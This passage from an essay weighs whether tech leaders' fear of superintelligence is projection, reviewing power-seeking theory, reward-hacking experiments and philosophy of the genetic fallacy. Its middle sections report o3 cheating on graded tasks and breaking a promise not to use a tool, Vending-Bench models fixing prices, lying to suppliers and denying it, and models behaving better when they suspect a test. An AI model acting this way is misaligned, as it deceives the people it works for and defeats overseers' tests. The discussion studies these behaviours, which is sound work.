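The four accounts make different predictions about who should be most afraid.

| Account | What the fearful see in the machine | Who should fear it most |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang | The ruthless growth of their own companies | Founders of the most aggressive companies |
| Pinker | A dominant male's urge to rule | The most domineering men |
| Cave | A rival with a better claim to the top rank | People whose status depends on being clever |
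| Rushkoff | Something that can rise above them | Billionaires who have risen above everyone else |

Chiang's prediction has done poorly so far, since several of the industry's most aggressive businessmen dismiss the danger. Cave's does a little better, since many AI researchers are worried and their status depends more on their intellect than on the size of any company. But they also know more about AI than most people, which could explain their worry just as well.

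A proper test of Chiang's claim would compare founders from several industries with people in less competitive work. Each participant would describe what a superintelligence would do, and judges who didn't know who wrote each description would rate how ruthless the machine was. Former colleagues would rate how ruthless each participant was, because people judge their own ruthlessness poorly. If Chiang is right, participants rated more ruthless should describe more ruthless machines, even among people who have read equally much about AI. If reading Bostrom predicts a ruthless machine and running a ruthless company doesn't, he is wrong.

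An experiment could also test for defensive projection. After their first study, Govorun and colleagues worried that students might have thought of the relevant traits sooner only because they had just been writing about them. Their second study therefore compared threats to the participant with threats to an acquaintance. Researchers could do the same with founders by asking half to write about a time they treated a competitor badly and half about a time an acquaintance did. If the first group then described a more ruthless AI than the second, that would be good evidence that discomfort about their own conduct was affecting how they pictured AI.

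Supporters of the thesis would have to commit to such predictions in advance. At the moment, they can explain a founder's fear of AI by saying that he sees himself in it, and a founder's calm by saying that he lacks insight into himself. If a critic accepts both explanations, nothing a tech leader believes about AI can count against the thesis.

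## Whether AI systems behave as feared, whoever is afraid of them

How a machine behaves doesn't depend on the psychology of the people who worry about it. Someone who distrusts everything Musk says can still examine the argument about which actions would serve a machine's goals and the experiments on current commercial AI systems.

### From the chess robot to a theorem

Omohundro set out the argument behind the chess robot in 2008. He held that nearly any goal, including playing chess, gives a system reasons to stay switched on and to acquire resources. It also gives the system a reason to stop anyone from replacing the goal, because a system with a different goal would no longer serve the present one. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected advanced systems to have them unless designers counteracted them. In Bostrom's more careful version from 2012, agents converge on a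 means if it would raise their chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations.

Both men argued in prose, which makes it hard to tell how many goals "nearly any" covers. Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a mathematical answer in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). They used a Markov decision process, which models the world as a set of states. At each step the agent sees its current state and chooses an action, which determines the odds of each possible next state. A reward function R gives every state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the largest possible total reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1.

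Turner and colleagues then defined an agent's power in a state s as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the largest total reward the agent could earn starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The fraction in front converts a total over all future steps into a typical reward per step. An agent therefore has a lot of power in a state if it could do well at many different things from there.

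A small example shows why power is often useful. Suppose a robot has two buttons. One switches it off for good, and the other opens a corridor with three rooms, any of which it can enter and stay in forever. If the robot cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, only these four final outcomes matter. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to them, and being switched off gets the highest reward in only six. In the other 18, staying on is optimal. With 99 rooms, staying on would be optimal in 99% of the arrangements.

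The theorem generalises this. If one choice leaves the agent a copy of every option that another choice would leave, plus further options, the first choice is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as the second. The robot in the example has no ambition or fear of death, and stays on because most of the outcomes it could be rewarded for are in the corridor.

### What the theorem assumes

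The 2021 proof covers agents that follow an optimal policy in a finite world whose current state they can always see, and no trained system is like that. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the requirement of an optimal policy and showed that similar results hold if a decision-maker is retargetable, meaning that changing a setting such as its reward function could direct it toward different outcomes.

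It is harder to show that training produces a system that pursues its reward at all. The system may come to pursue something else, as a dog taught to fetch with biscuits may end up loving sticks. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), makes its prediction conditional on this: trained systems should tend to seek power "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on".

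The theorem also counts every arrangement of rewards equally, but developers don't choose rewards at random. Someone who wants a robot that accepts being switched off will look for one of the six suitable arrangements, and if she can find one, it doesn't matter that there are more unsuitable ones. So a lot depends on how well developers can choose rewards that produce the behavior they want, and they sometimes fail in strange ways. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), an overview from the research institute that Yudkowsky founded, describes an OpenAI program that scored other models' answers during training and gave higher scores to those that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention them, OpenAI used some of that output to train newer models, and several developed a harmless but unintended fixation on mischievous creatures.

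The philosopher Sharadin raises a more basic difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom's argument requires that resources and survival "promote" most goals, so it needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. If anything that makes achieving a goal slightly more likely promotes it, then convergence is easy to establish. But the resulting reasons to seek resources and survival may be very weak, and other considerations could outweigh them, as they do when Thorstad decides not to rob a bank.

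Power in the theorem also means only having options, and the robot that stays on takes nothing from anyone. A disaster follows only if one also assumes that the machine's options compete with people's and that the machine is strong enough to win. The mathematics therefore gives some reason to expect a capable machine with a badly chosen goal to resist being switched off, but it does not show how often training will produce such a machine.

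### Whether a clever machine would stop and think

Chiang expects a truly intelligent machine to have the insight to ask whether its plan is a good idea. This could mean that the machine would recognise a bad plan, or that recognising a bad plan would make it stop.

The second claim is harder to defend. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues that superintelligent agents could have essentially any goal. One of his examples is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI would learn what people think of its plans, as it would any other fact about its surroundings, but nothing in its definition lets that knowledge change its goal. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computation. Real AI systems learn from human writing, which often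 shows people changing their minds, so they might behave differently.

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, published evidence on whether AI systems behave as feared in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking is when an AI system scores well on its task by means its makers did not intend. The paper is mainly about OpenAI's o3 model. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and returned that. The program also disabled the step needed to time it properly, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

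METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. o3 didn't always recognise its cheating. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its reward hacking was what the user wanted. But it did recognise the cheat in the graphics chip case, so a misunderstanding can't explain what it had done.

A defender of Chiang could point out that METR asked the question afterwards, and that o3 might have behaved better if it had considered the matter first. METR tried something close to this on another task by adding a sentence to the instructions. With the original instructions, o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs. When METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, it planned to cheat in 19 of 20, according to MIRI. The difference could easily be chance, but the reminder didn't help. When the instructions presented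 the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

People who attempted the same tasks could earn money for high scores, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. The comparison is slightly biased against o3, because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did.

The cheating was also concentrated in particular tasks. METR found it in only 0.7% of o3's runs on a broad set of software tasks, but it was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring program there.

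### Knowing that something is wrong and caring about it

For a machine, knowing that an action is wrong can mean identifying it as wrong when considering the matter, and caring can mean that this judgment changes what the machine does. Researchers can test for both without deciding whether the machine has feelings. In the graphics chip task, o3 knew in this sense that its action was wrong but did not care enough to stop.

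Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI then tested whether a model does what its developer wants or what its grader, the automatic program that scores its work, rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used versions of o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which was meant to make the model more capable and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented memos, articles and other documents in which OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty but the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means. They trained a second copy on documents with the two reversed. The documents never described how an AI had behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

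Each copy then got a programming task that required an editing tool it had to promise a supervisor never to use. The later version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned the grader rewarded honesty. For the earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In one run, which the researchers picked as a striking example, the later version called its plan "explicit deception" and carried it out.

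The second copy of the later version kept its word nine times out of ten, apparently because it predicted that honesty would score well. Anyone who had seen only that copy would have thought it honest. This result also bears on the condition in Turner's thesis, because it suggests that training a model on scores can make it pursue them. In further support, Højmark and colleagues found that the grader's influence on trivial matters, such as which quotation marks the model used in its code, tended to grow during the training run.

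This calls for caution because the evidence on how the tendency grows comes from a single training run, and the versions of o3 studied were not the one OpenAI released. Training a model on invented documents may also change more than its beliefs about graders. Most of the tasks were short, and a model that tries to score well on a few hours of programming may not pursue any goal beyond the task.

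Still, these results count against the stronger form of Chiang's claim. A model can recognise that it is doing something it shouldn't and do it anyway, and o3 was clever enough to find loopholes that its testers had missed. Greater intelligence might lead to better conduct, but it hasn't done so reliably so far.

### A year behind the vending machine

Running a business, unlike programming, gives a model an incentive to behave like a ruthless company. The company Andon Labs has been testing how AI systems run businesses since early 2025. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the first version of the test, in which a model ran a simulated vending machine. None of the models behaved like an unstoppable maximizer. The better ones usually made a profit, but every model had some runs in which it forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or had what Petersson calls a "meltdown".

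In the second version, a model gets $500 and a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end. The instructions tell it to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance. There is also an "Arena", where several models run machines at the same location and can write to each other.

By February 2026 the models were much better at making money. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished its year with $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then decided not to pay because "every dollar matters". In the Arena, Claude got its competitors to fix prices, and bottled water rose to $3. "My pricing coordination worked!" it wrote, according to Futurism. It also directed competitors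 to expensive suppliers and months later denied having done so.

The models since then have not become steadily better or worse behaved:

- Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) still joined price cartels, though less often. Andon Labs found no deception or power-seeking of the earlier kind, and it earned less money, as the title of Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) indicates: "Better Alignment, Worse Performance".
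- Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) went back to lying to suppliers about rival offers. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate his prices. In a separate set of business simulations, it formed cartels in nine of 12 runs, compared with four for Opus 4.8, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.
- Claude Opus 5 (August 2026) broke 11 truces with its competitors, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that it paid its customers refunds of only $8.54 in total across six Arena games.
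- Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 (September 2026) did not fix prices, but all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol earned by far the most of the three, an average of $14,428, as Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports.

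Fable 5's plan for its competitor looks like instrumental convergence on a very small scale. Its instructions mentioned only money, and it planned to gain control over someone else as a way to make money. But business books recommend the same tactic, and its training data probably included many of them, so it may have been copying people rather than working out for itself that power would be useful.

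Opus 5 also provides a good test of Chiang's idea about insight. It wrote at one point that fixing prices could break the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements. This resembles the behavior of the managers Chiang describes, who can see what they are doing but have no reward for stopping.

Some models refused to act improperly. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited ethics when it refused, while Opus 4.8 cited the possible consequences. Sonnet 4.5's answer is closer to what Chiang hopes for. A model that behaves well because of the consequences might behave worse once it is powerful enough to avoid them, though the reason a model gives may not be what caused its behavior.

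### What happens when researchers train a model to sell

The vending machine results come from finished products that differ in many ways, so they can't show what made the models dishonest. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) compared the same models before and after training them to compete. The title comes from an essay by Scott Alexander, Chiang's critic, about competition that makes everyone sacrifice what they value.

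El and Zou had two small models, Llama and Qwen, each write pairs of sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. Another AI played 20 customers, who chose the pitch they preferred from each pair. In one method, the researchers then trained the model on the winning pitches. In the other, they also trained it to predict what the customers would say about the pitches. They told the models to stay truthful, and used a separate AI to compare the pitches with the original product descriptions and flag those that misrepresented the product.

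El and Zou summarise the result as a 6.3% increase in sales accompanied by a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The first produced the 6.3% gain, which means customers preferred the trained model's pitch to the untrained model's about 56% of the time instead of 50%. The second produced a 5.9% gain in sales and the 14.0% rise in deception. That rise took the share of pitches that misrepresented the product from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more in every 1,000.

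Under the first method, Qwen's misrepresentations rose from 0.91% to 1.43% of pitches, but its sales barely increased. Qwen changed more when El and Zou trained it to write popular social media posts about the news. Under the second method, disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of its posts, while Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Harmful behaviour increased in nine of the ten cases they examined.

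Real people preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the untrained model's in 56.2% of 925 choices. This confirms that training made the pitches more persuasive, but not that the false claims were the reason. Some of the invented details were small, such as describing a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. The study is good evidence that rewarding a model for winning customers can make it less honest, but fairly weak evidence that it makes a model much less honest.

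### A likeness that companies pass on

Chiang thinks AI resembles companies only in technologists' imaginations. Alexander thinks the two are alike because both are optimizers. These experiments suggest another explanation, that the resemblance is real and exists because companies train AI systems on their own goals.

A company can pass on its character in several ways. It can tell a model to maximize profit, as Andon Labs does, and a model that lies to a supplier may then be doing so only because of that instruction. It can reward the model during training for whatever wins customers, as El and Zou did, and the habit may remain when the instructions change. Models are also trained on a great deal of text about how people do business, including how they haggle. Andon Labs favours training as an explanation, suggesting that models misbehave if training rewards them for it and then rationalise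 what they have done.

The uneven record of the Claude models fits this. Opus 4.8 was milder than its predecessors, but Fable 5, tested less than two weeks later, was more ruthless again. If ruthlessness came with intelligence, we might expect each new model to be more ruthless than the last. Changes in Anthropic's training could explain the uneven record, but this is a guess because outsiders can't see most of that training.

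Inheritance explains the haggling better than it explains the cheating on programming tasks. No software company wants to sell programs that only appear to work, and METR points out that reward hacking hurts developers' profits. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, the later version of o3 went against what it believed OpenAI's leaders wanted. If it had inherited OpenAI's goals, it should have done what they wanted, but it followed OpenAI's scoring system instead.

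El and Zou's other tasks raise a similar doubt. When they trained the models to win votes for political candidates, disinformation rose from 5.70% to 6.97% of Qwen's messages under the first method and from 5.08% to 6.41% of Llama's. Since candidates aren't companies, the common factor seems to be training a model to win approval from people who can't easily check its claims, which a charity or a government could also do. An experimenter could test this by training one copy of a model to raise money for a charity and another to sell products, then comparing how often they lie.

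If AI systems partly inherit their likeness to the companies that make them, the critics are right that AI can take on those companies' vices, and changing what the companies reward would help. But inheritance also undermines using the likeness to dismiss the danger, because a tech leader who expects AI to behave like his company may be making a sound forecast about a system his company is training. Inheritance can't explain the warnings of 2014 to 2017, though, because these models did not exist yet.

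### From broken promises to catastrophe

None of these experiments shows that AI will cause human extinction. METR described the cheating it saw as fairly benign, because o3 was open about its methods and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. The vending machine models cheated imaginary suppliers out of small sums. To cause a catastrophe, a machine would have to pursue a harmful goal for a long time, with enough power to defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

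The experiments do support two premises of the argument that AI is dangerous. Training can give a system aims that its makers didn't want, and a system will sometimes take an action that it can identify as wrong. The harm was small partly because the systems had little to work with. They might not do serious harm if they had more, but the small harm in the experiments is not good evidence that they wouldn't.

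Tests can also mislead because models recognise them. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 suspected it was in Vending-Bench and remembered details from a paper about the test. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap, placed only small orders and came 12th. If a model thinks its suppliers are imaginary, lying to them is more like bluffing in a game than committing fraud.

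Recognising a test can also make a model look better than it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a set of tests, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. In one test, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the instructions said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. peralice calls these results very tentative, but they suggest that good conduct in a test, like bad conduct, may not carry over to real work.

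Andon Labs has since had three leading models run real businesses in its *Make Me a Million-Bench*. The models came up with their own companies, including one called Same Day Funeral Programs, and tried to make a profit from actual customers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each of the 15 businesses started with $1,000 and lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales. The models evidently came nowhere near dominating a market, but they had only 77 hours, and few human founders make a profit in their first three days.

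## When the origin of a belief counts against it

Musk warned about superintelligence years before METR caught o3 cheating on a programming task, so a critic can accept all the recent evidence about AI systems and still say that his fear came from his experience of business. Whether that is a reason to take the fear less seriously depends on how a belief's origin bears on its truth, which philosophers have long argued about.

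### The genetic fallacy and Ezekiel Bulver

Logicians have warned for about a century against judging beliefs by their origins. In 1926 the philosopher Mortimer Adler accused a popular history of philosophy of "the fallacy of genetic interpretation", and Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel discussed the mistake in their 1934 textbook, *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method*. According to Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, the term "genetic fallacy" at first meant confusing a scientific theory's history with its logical structure, and later came to cover beliefs of any kind. Klement points out that if somebody believes the cat is on the mat, only the cat's position decides whether the belief is true, regardless of whether the believer is a priest or a convict, or whether a blow to the head caused the belief.

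C. S. Lewis named one version of the fallacy "Bulverism" in a 1941 essay, after an imaginary boy called Ezekiel Bulver. Bulver hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother answer, "Oh, you say that because you are a man." According to A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), Bulver realizes at once that he need never refute anybody, because he can assume that his opponents are wrong and explain their error. Lewis had Freudians and Marxists in mind, according to FEE, an American free-market foundation. For example, if people called Elizabeth I a great queen, a Freudian could reply that they all had a mother-complex.

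Lewis explained what was wrong with this by imagining a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has a large balance at the bank. If you suspect him of wishful thinking, you have to check the sum yourself, because studying his psychology won't tell you whether he has the money. His psychology becomes relevant only if you find a mistake and want to explain why he made it.

Part of Chiang's 2017 essay follows Bulver's method, treating the strawberry story as absurd and then asking why technologists believe it. But Chiang also argued from the limits of AlphaGo Zero that superintelligence was far off. Pinker attributed the fear to male psychology, much as Bulver's mother dismissed her husband's argument because he was a man, but he too gave separate reasons for doubting the danger. Lewis would have had little reason to object to either man's diagnosis if those separate reasons were good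 enough.

His rule works less well when nobody can do the sum. A bank's customer who can't see its books would be sensible to ask whether the banker gains by saying that all is well.

*The Genetic Fallacy* (Yudkowsky, 2008) allows that a belief's origin can sometimes count against it. Yudkowsky distinguishes what first caused a belief from the support it has now. The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but so many experiments have since confirmed the structure that the dream no longer matters. Where the evidence is less clear, Yudkowsky thinks people should pay attention to sources, and should distrust anyone with suspect motives who offers no argument beyond their own authority. When technical arguments exist, he thinks they take priority over psychoanalysing the people involved. This rule suits Yudkowsky, who was already known for arguing that AI was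 dangerous, but rejecting it for that reason would commit the genetic fallacy.

He also advises people who discover that they got an idea from a bad source to reconsider it from the beginning. Someone who first heard about superintelligence from Musk and no longer trusts him, for example, shouldn't just adopt the opposite view, because a bad source isn't reliably wrong.

### When causes do matter

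Klement makes the same point more precisely. An unreliable way of forming beliefs is haphazard, like consulting a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random. Even the eight-ball is right about half the time, so learning that somebody used one does not show that their belief is false. That would take a method that is wrong much more often than right, such as a teenager's policy of believing the opposite of whatever his parents believe. Such methods are rare, and nobody has shown that projection is one of them. People are often right to assume that others resemble them.

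An account of a belief's origin can properly defeat one kind of argument, the kind that treats the existence of the belief as evidence that it is true. Suppose someone argues that the heads of AI companies know more about AI than anyone else, and that the best explanation of their fear is that they have seen something frightening. People often reason this way, and sometimes they are right to. Klement gives the example of being confident that the next Olympics will be in Athens without remembering why. He would trust the belief because he probably read it in a newspaper. A critic can answer such an argument by offering a better explanation of the belief, and the projection thesis would be a legitimate answer of this kind. If the thesis is true, the argument from the leaders' fear fails, though its conclusion could still be correct.

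But the cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) begins with a man who thinks his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. This memory both causes his belief and justifies it. A tech leader's business experience could likewise be evidence, if he expects AI to be ruthless because he has seen what companies reward and knows that such companies will build it. It isn't evidence if he just can't imagine a powerful thing that behaves differently from himself. Chiang's essay doesn't distinguish these two cases, and they would look alike in a public speech.

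Philosophers disagree about how much you should worry after learning that something irrelevant influenced one of your beliefs. White doubts that this discovery alone does much to undermine the belief. Katia Vavova argues in *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) that you should lose confidence to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. A reason is independent if it does not assume an answer to the question in dispute. By this standard, a critic who wanted to discredit Musk's fear would need evidence that people in his position tend to misjudge machines, and could not just assume that superintelligence is a fantasy.

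Amia Srinivasan's *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019) raises a difficulty for sweeping suspicion of this kind. Every belief has a history that could have gone differently, so if that were enough to discredit a belief, hardly any would survive, including the belief that tech leaders are projecting. She also considers the possibility that some people are lucky in their histories. A person brought up in the right place may have learned to see something others miss, even if she cannot prove to them that her upbringing was better.

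### Trusting a speaker and checking an argument

Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes testimony from argument. A known liar's record is a good reason to doubt him when he says he saw a burglar, but it has no bearing on whether a proof he offers is valid. Musk was giving testimony when he told the governors that he had seen cutting-edge AI, whereas Omohundro's reasoning about the chess robot is an argument.

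Most warnings about AI combine testimony with argument. Suppose an executive says that his company's unreleased model resisted being switched off, and that a stronger model could therefore do serious harm. Anyone can examine the step from the first claim to the second, but the public has to take the first claim on trust unless outsiders have tested the model. The executive's motives are relevant only to the first claim.

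The origin of a belief can also affect how confident people should be that they have checked the argument for it properly. Klement imagines a mathematician who has proved a surprising theorem and trusts the proof because her proofs are usually sound. If she then remembers that she wrote it in a hurry, under pressure to publish, she has a reason to doubt that she would have noticed a mistake. The proof is as valid or invalid as before, and the remedy is to check it again or have a rested colleague do so. Similarly, an engineer whose job depends on his company's product should be slow to trust his conclusion that the product's safety tests are adequate.

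### The debunking argument applied to tech leaders

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief loses its support because of where it came from. It usually goes like this:

1. Some influence, X, caused the belief.
2. X does not track the truth. It would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true.
3. Nothing else supports the belief.
4. So people should be less confident of it.

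According to the projection thesis, tech leaders fear superintelligence because they have run ruthless companies. The evidence for this is poor. Several of the industry's most aggressive businessmen are calm about superintelligence, and Legg and Amodei were worried before either ran a large company. The thesis would also have to explain why the fearful leaders hold the belief now. A founder might start worrying because a superintelligence reminds him of his own firm, then read Omohundro and find that the reasoning holds up. How his worry began would then have about as little bearing on whether it is justified as Kekulé's dream has on whether benzene is a ring.

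It is harder to say whether the experience tracks the truth. If leaders saw their own ruthlessness in anything powerful and new, we might expect them to fear many technologies. Yet Musk has built a career on rockets and electric cars and doesn't say that either will end civilisation. This suggests that he fears something particular to AI. A critic could reply that nobody imagines a rocket as having goals, so AI is the only technology available to project onto. That is reasonable, but the critic would then be conceding that AI differs from the other technologies in a way that matters to the danger.

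The argument fails most clearly at the claim that nothing else supports the belief. Mathematical work on power-seeking and experiments on AI systems provide independent evidence, and people with no company to run worried about machines long before tech leaders did. A leader who is unaware of all this might have an unjustified fear, but the debunking argument would then apply only to him and to people who take his word for it, not to someone who worries about superintelligence because of Turner's theorem.

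### How far confidence should fall

Suppose all the steps did succeed. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much difference they would make. It starts with someone who has not yet considered what tech leaders think and who puts the probability of a serious risk from superintelligence at 10%.

This person then learns that many tech leaders are afraid. She thinks there is a 0.6 probability that they would be afraid if the risk were real, and a 0.2 probability that they would be afraid if it weren't. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

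(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%

Suppose there are 1,000 possible worlds. The risk is real in 100 of them, and the leaders are afraid in 60 of those. They are also afraid in 180 of the 900 worlds with no serious risk. So the leaders are afraid in 240 worlds, and the risk is real in a quarter of those.

Now suppose she reads Chiang and decides that men who run such companies would imagine a ruthless machine whether or not the danger was real. She changes the second probability from 0.2 to 0.6. The leaders are now afraid in 60 of the 100 dangerous worlds and in 540 of the 900 safe ones. They are right in 60 of those 600 worlds, so her belief returns to 10%. It does not fall to zero, because the projection thesis has only removed the leaders' fear as a reason for believing in the risk, and she still has whatever reasons she had before she heard about them.

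She may be unsure about the thesis. If she had thought there was a 50% chance that projection would explain the leaders' fear, the probability that they would be afraid without a real risk would be 0.4, halfway between 0.2 and 0.6, and her belief would end up at about 14%.

| What she thinks of the leaders' fear | Probability of fear if the risk is real | Probability of fear if it isn't | Her belief in the risk |
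|---|---|---|---|
| It is a fairly good sign of danger | 0.6 | 0.2 | 25% |
| Projection may or may not explain it | 0.6 | 0.4 | 14% |
| Projection explains it completely | 0.6 | 0.6 | 10% |
| It is likelier when there is no danger | 0.2 | 0.6 | 4% |

The fear is evidence against the risk only in the last case. To defend that case, a critic would have to argue that leaders are more likely to give warnings when there is nothing to warn about. This isn't absurd, since cigarette companies did not advertise the danger of their products, and a company with a truly dangerous AI might also keep quiet. But that would explain only what companies say in public, not why OpenAI's founders expressed the same fear to each other in private emails.

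Anyone who fully accepts the projection thesis should also stop citing calm leaders as evidence. In the first row of the table, a leader's calm would lower her belief from 10% to about 5%. But if fear is equally likely whether or not the danger is real, so is calm, and the confidence of Huang or Andreessen gives her no reason to change her belief.

Suppose she next learns of independent evidence that is four times as likely to exist if the risk is real as if it isn't. Starting from 10%, her belief rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9), which is about 31%. It would have risen to about 57% if she had also kept her original view of the leaders' fear, so the projection thesis, if true, makes a considerable difference. But 31% is still three times what she started with. (The 57% assumes that the leaders did not become afraid because of the same evidence, which would otherwise count twice.)

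### Inside and outside arguments

More than a year before Chiang's essay and Doctorow's remark about projection, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski used a similar image in *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the text of a talk he gave in Zagreb. He compared people who worry about AI to nine-year-olds camping in the backyard who cast their own shadows on the tent with flashlights and mistake them for a monster.

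Cegłowski's talk also offers the best defence of paying attention to who holds a belief. Suppose some people in robes come to your door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. You could take the inside view and question them about their evidence, and after an hour their answers might completely convince you. Or you could take the outside view and notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison. Cegłowski would trust the outside view here, and most people would agree.

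He applies both views to superintelligence. His inside arguments are about minds and machines. He says Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats, so a very intelligent machine might also fail to get people to do what it wants. His outside arguments are about the believers. He says they multiply enormous numbers by tiny probabilities, they have invented a religion with an all-powerful being who may save or damn them, and the rich ones think they are Batman.

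The outside view is useful to people who can't judge the arguments, or who have learned not to trust their own reactions to them. Cegłowski puts himself in the second group. As a young man, he used to listen to a radio show about conspiracy theories while driving home through the forests of Vermont, and he sometimes pulled over under a streetlight because he was sure a UFO was about to abduct him. If someone finds every strange story convincing, his belief in a new one is poor evidence for it, and he would be right to stay close to what he believed before.

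It is less clear which group the people who worry about AI resemble. People ignore the visitors in robes because they know how predictions of that kind have turned out. But the worriers also resemble the physicists at Los Alamos, whom Cegłowski describes at the start of his talk. In 1945 somebody there asked whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Cegłowski calls this "a legitimate concern", though it must have sounded deranged from the outside. The physicists settled the question with an inside argument, by calculating that there was a satisfactory margin of safety, and nobody could have settled it by studying the personality of whoever first raised it.

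Another advantage of inside arguments is that new evidence can show they are wrong. Cegłowski expected people to spend decades raising an AI before it was clever enough to be dangerous, because intelligent animals have long childhoods. Developers now train capable systems in months, which weakens that argument. His complaint about Batman hasn't been weakened, but only because it never depended on what machines could do. Rich men could have such fantasies whether AI was dangerous or harmless, so as evidence about the danger, the complaint is like the third row of the table.

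Cegłowski also suggests that the fear can cause the ruthlessness. Bostrom lists skills that an AI would need to take over the world, including strategy, social manipulation and hacking. Cegłowski thinks that believers in Silicon Valley have begun to practise these skills, which he calls "AI cosplay". His main example is Altman, whom ChatGPT would make famous years later. If Cegłowski is right, a tech leader may resemble the imagined machine because he has thought about it for so long, and the resemblance would be much weaker evidence that he based the machine on himself. Cegłowski speaks of a feedback loop, so he probably thinks the influence runs both ways.

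### Turning the diagnosis on the critics

Doctorow and Chiang have spent years criticising big companies. Both therefore have a motive to deny that AI could be the greater danger, since a greater danger would draw attention away from corporations. One could argue, as Chiang's essay does about tech leaders, that they see a corporation in the paperclip maximizer because of their own preoccupation with corporations.

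Alexander had already attacked Chiang's diagnosis in 2018. In *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, he argues that people can trade accusations of bias endlessly, because for any question someone can name a bias that favours either answer. People might support a moon colony because of science-fiction films or lobbying by Boeing, or oppose it because they dislike technology or have evolved to prefer forests. He adds that people notice bias mainly when it hurts their own side, and describes a study in which supporters of Israel and supporters of the Palestinians watched the same video, meant to be neutral, and each group thought it favoured the other.

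Both diagnoses may be true. Tech leaders may be projecting, and their critics may be letting a dislike of corporations decide a question about machines. If so, neither group's opinion is much use as evidence. If Doctorow would have dismissed the danger whether or not it was real, his dismissal leaves the person in the example at 10%, where the debunked fear left her. Exposing either side's motives doesn't settle whether the danger is real, so she has to go back to the evidence about AI.

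One diagnosis of bias may still have better evidence than the other. Doctorow disagrees with Bengio, a scientist whose aims he mostly shares, so hostility to the people who warn about superintelligence can't be his only reason for doubting their warnings. Losing trust would also affect the two sides differently. Tech leaders sometimes ask people to believe them about systems that outsiders can't inspect, and a reader who stops trusting them loses that information. Chiang mostly reasons from public facts, which a reader who distrusts him can still check, but his claims about how technologists think are an exception.

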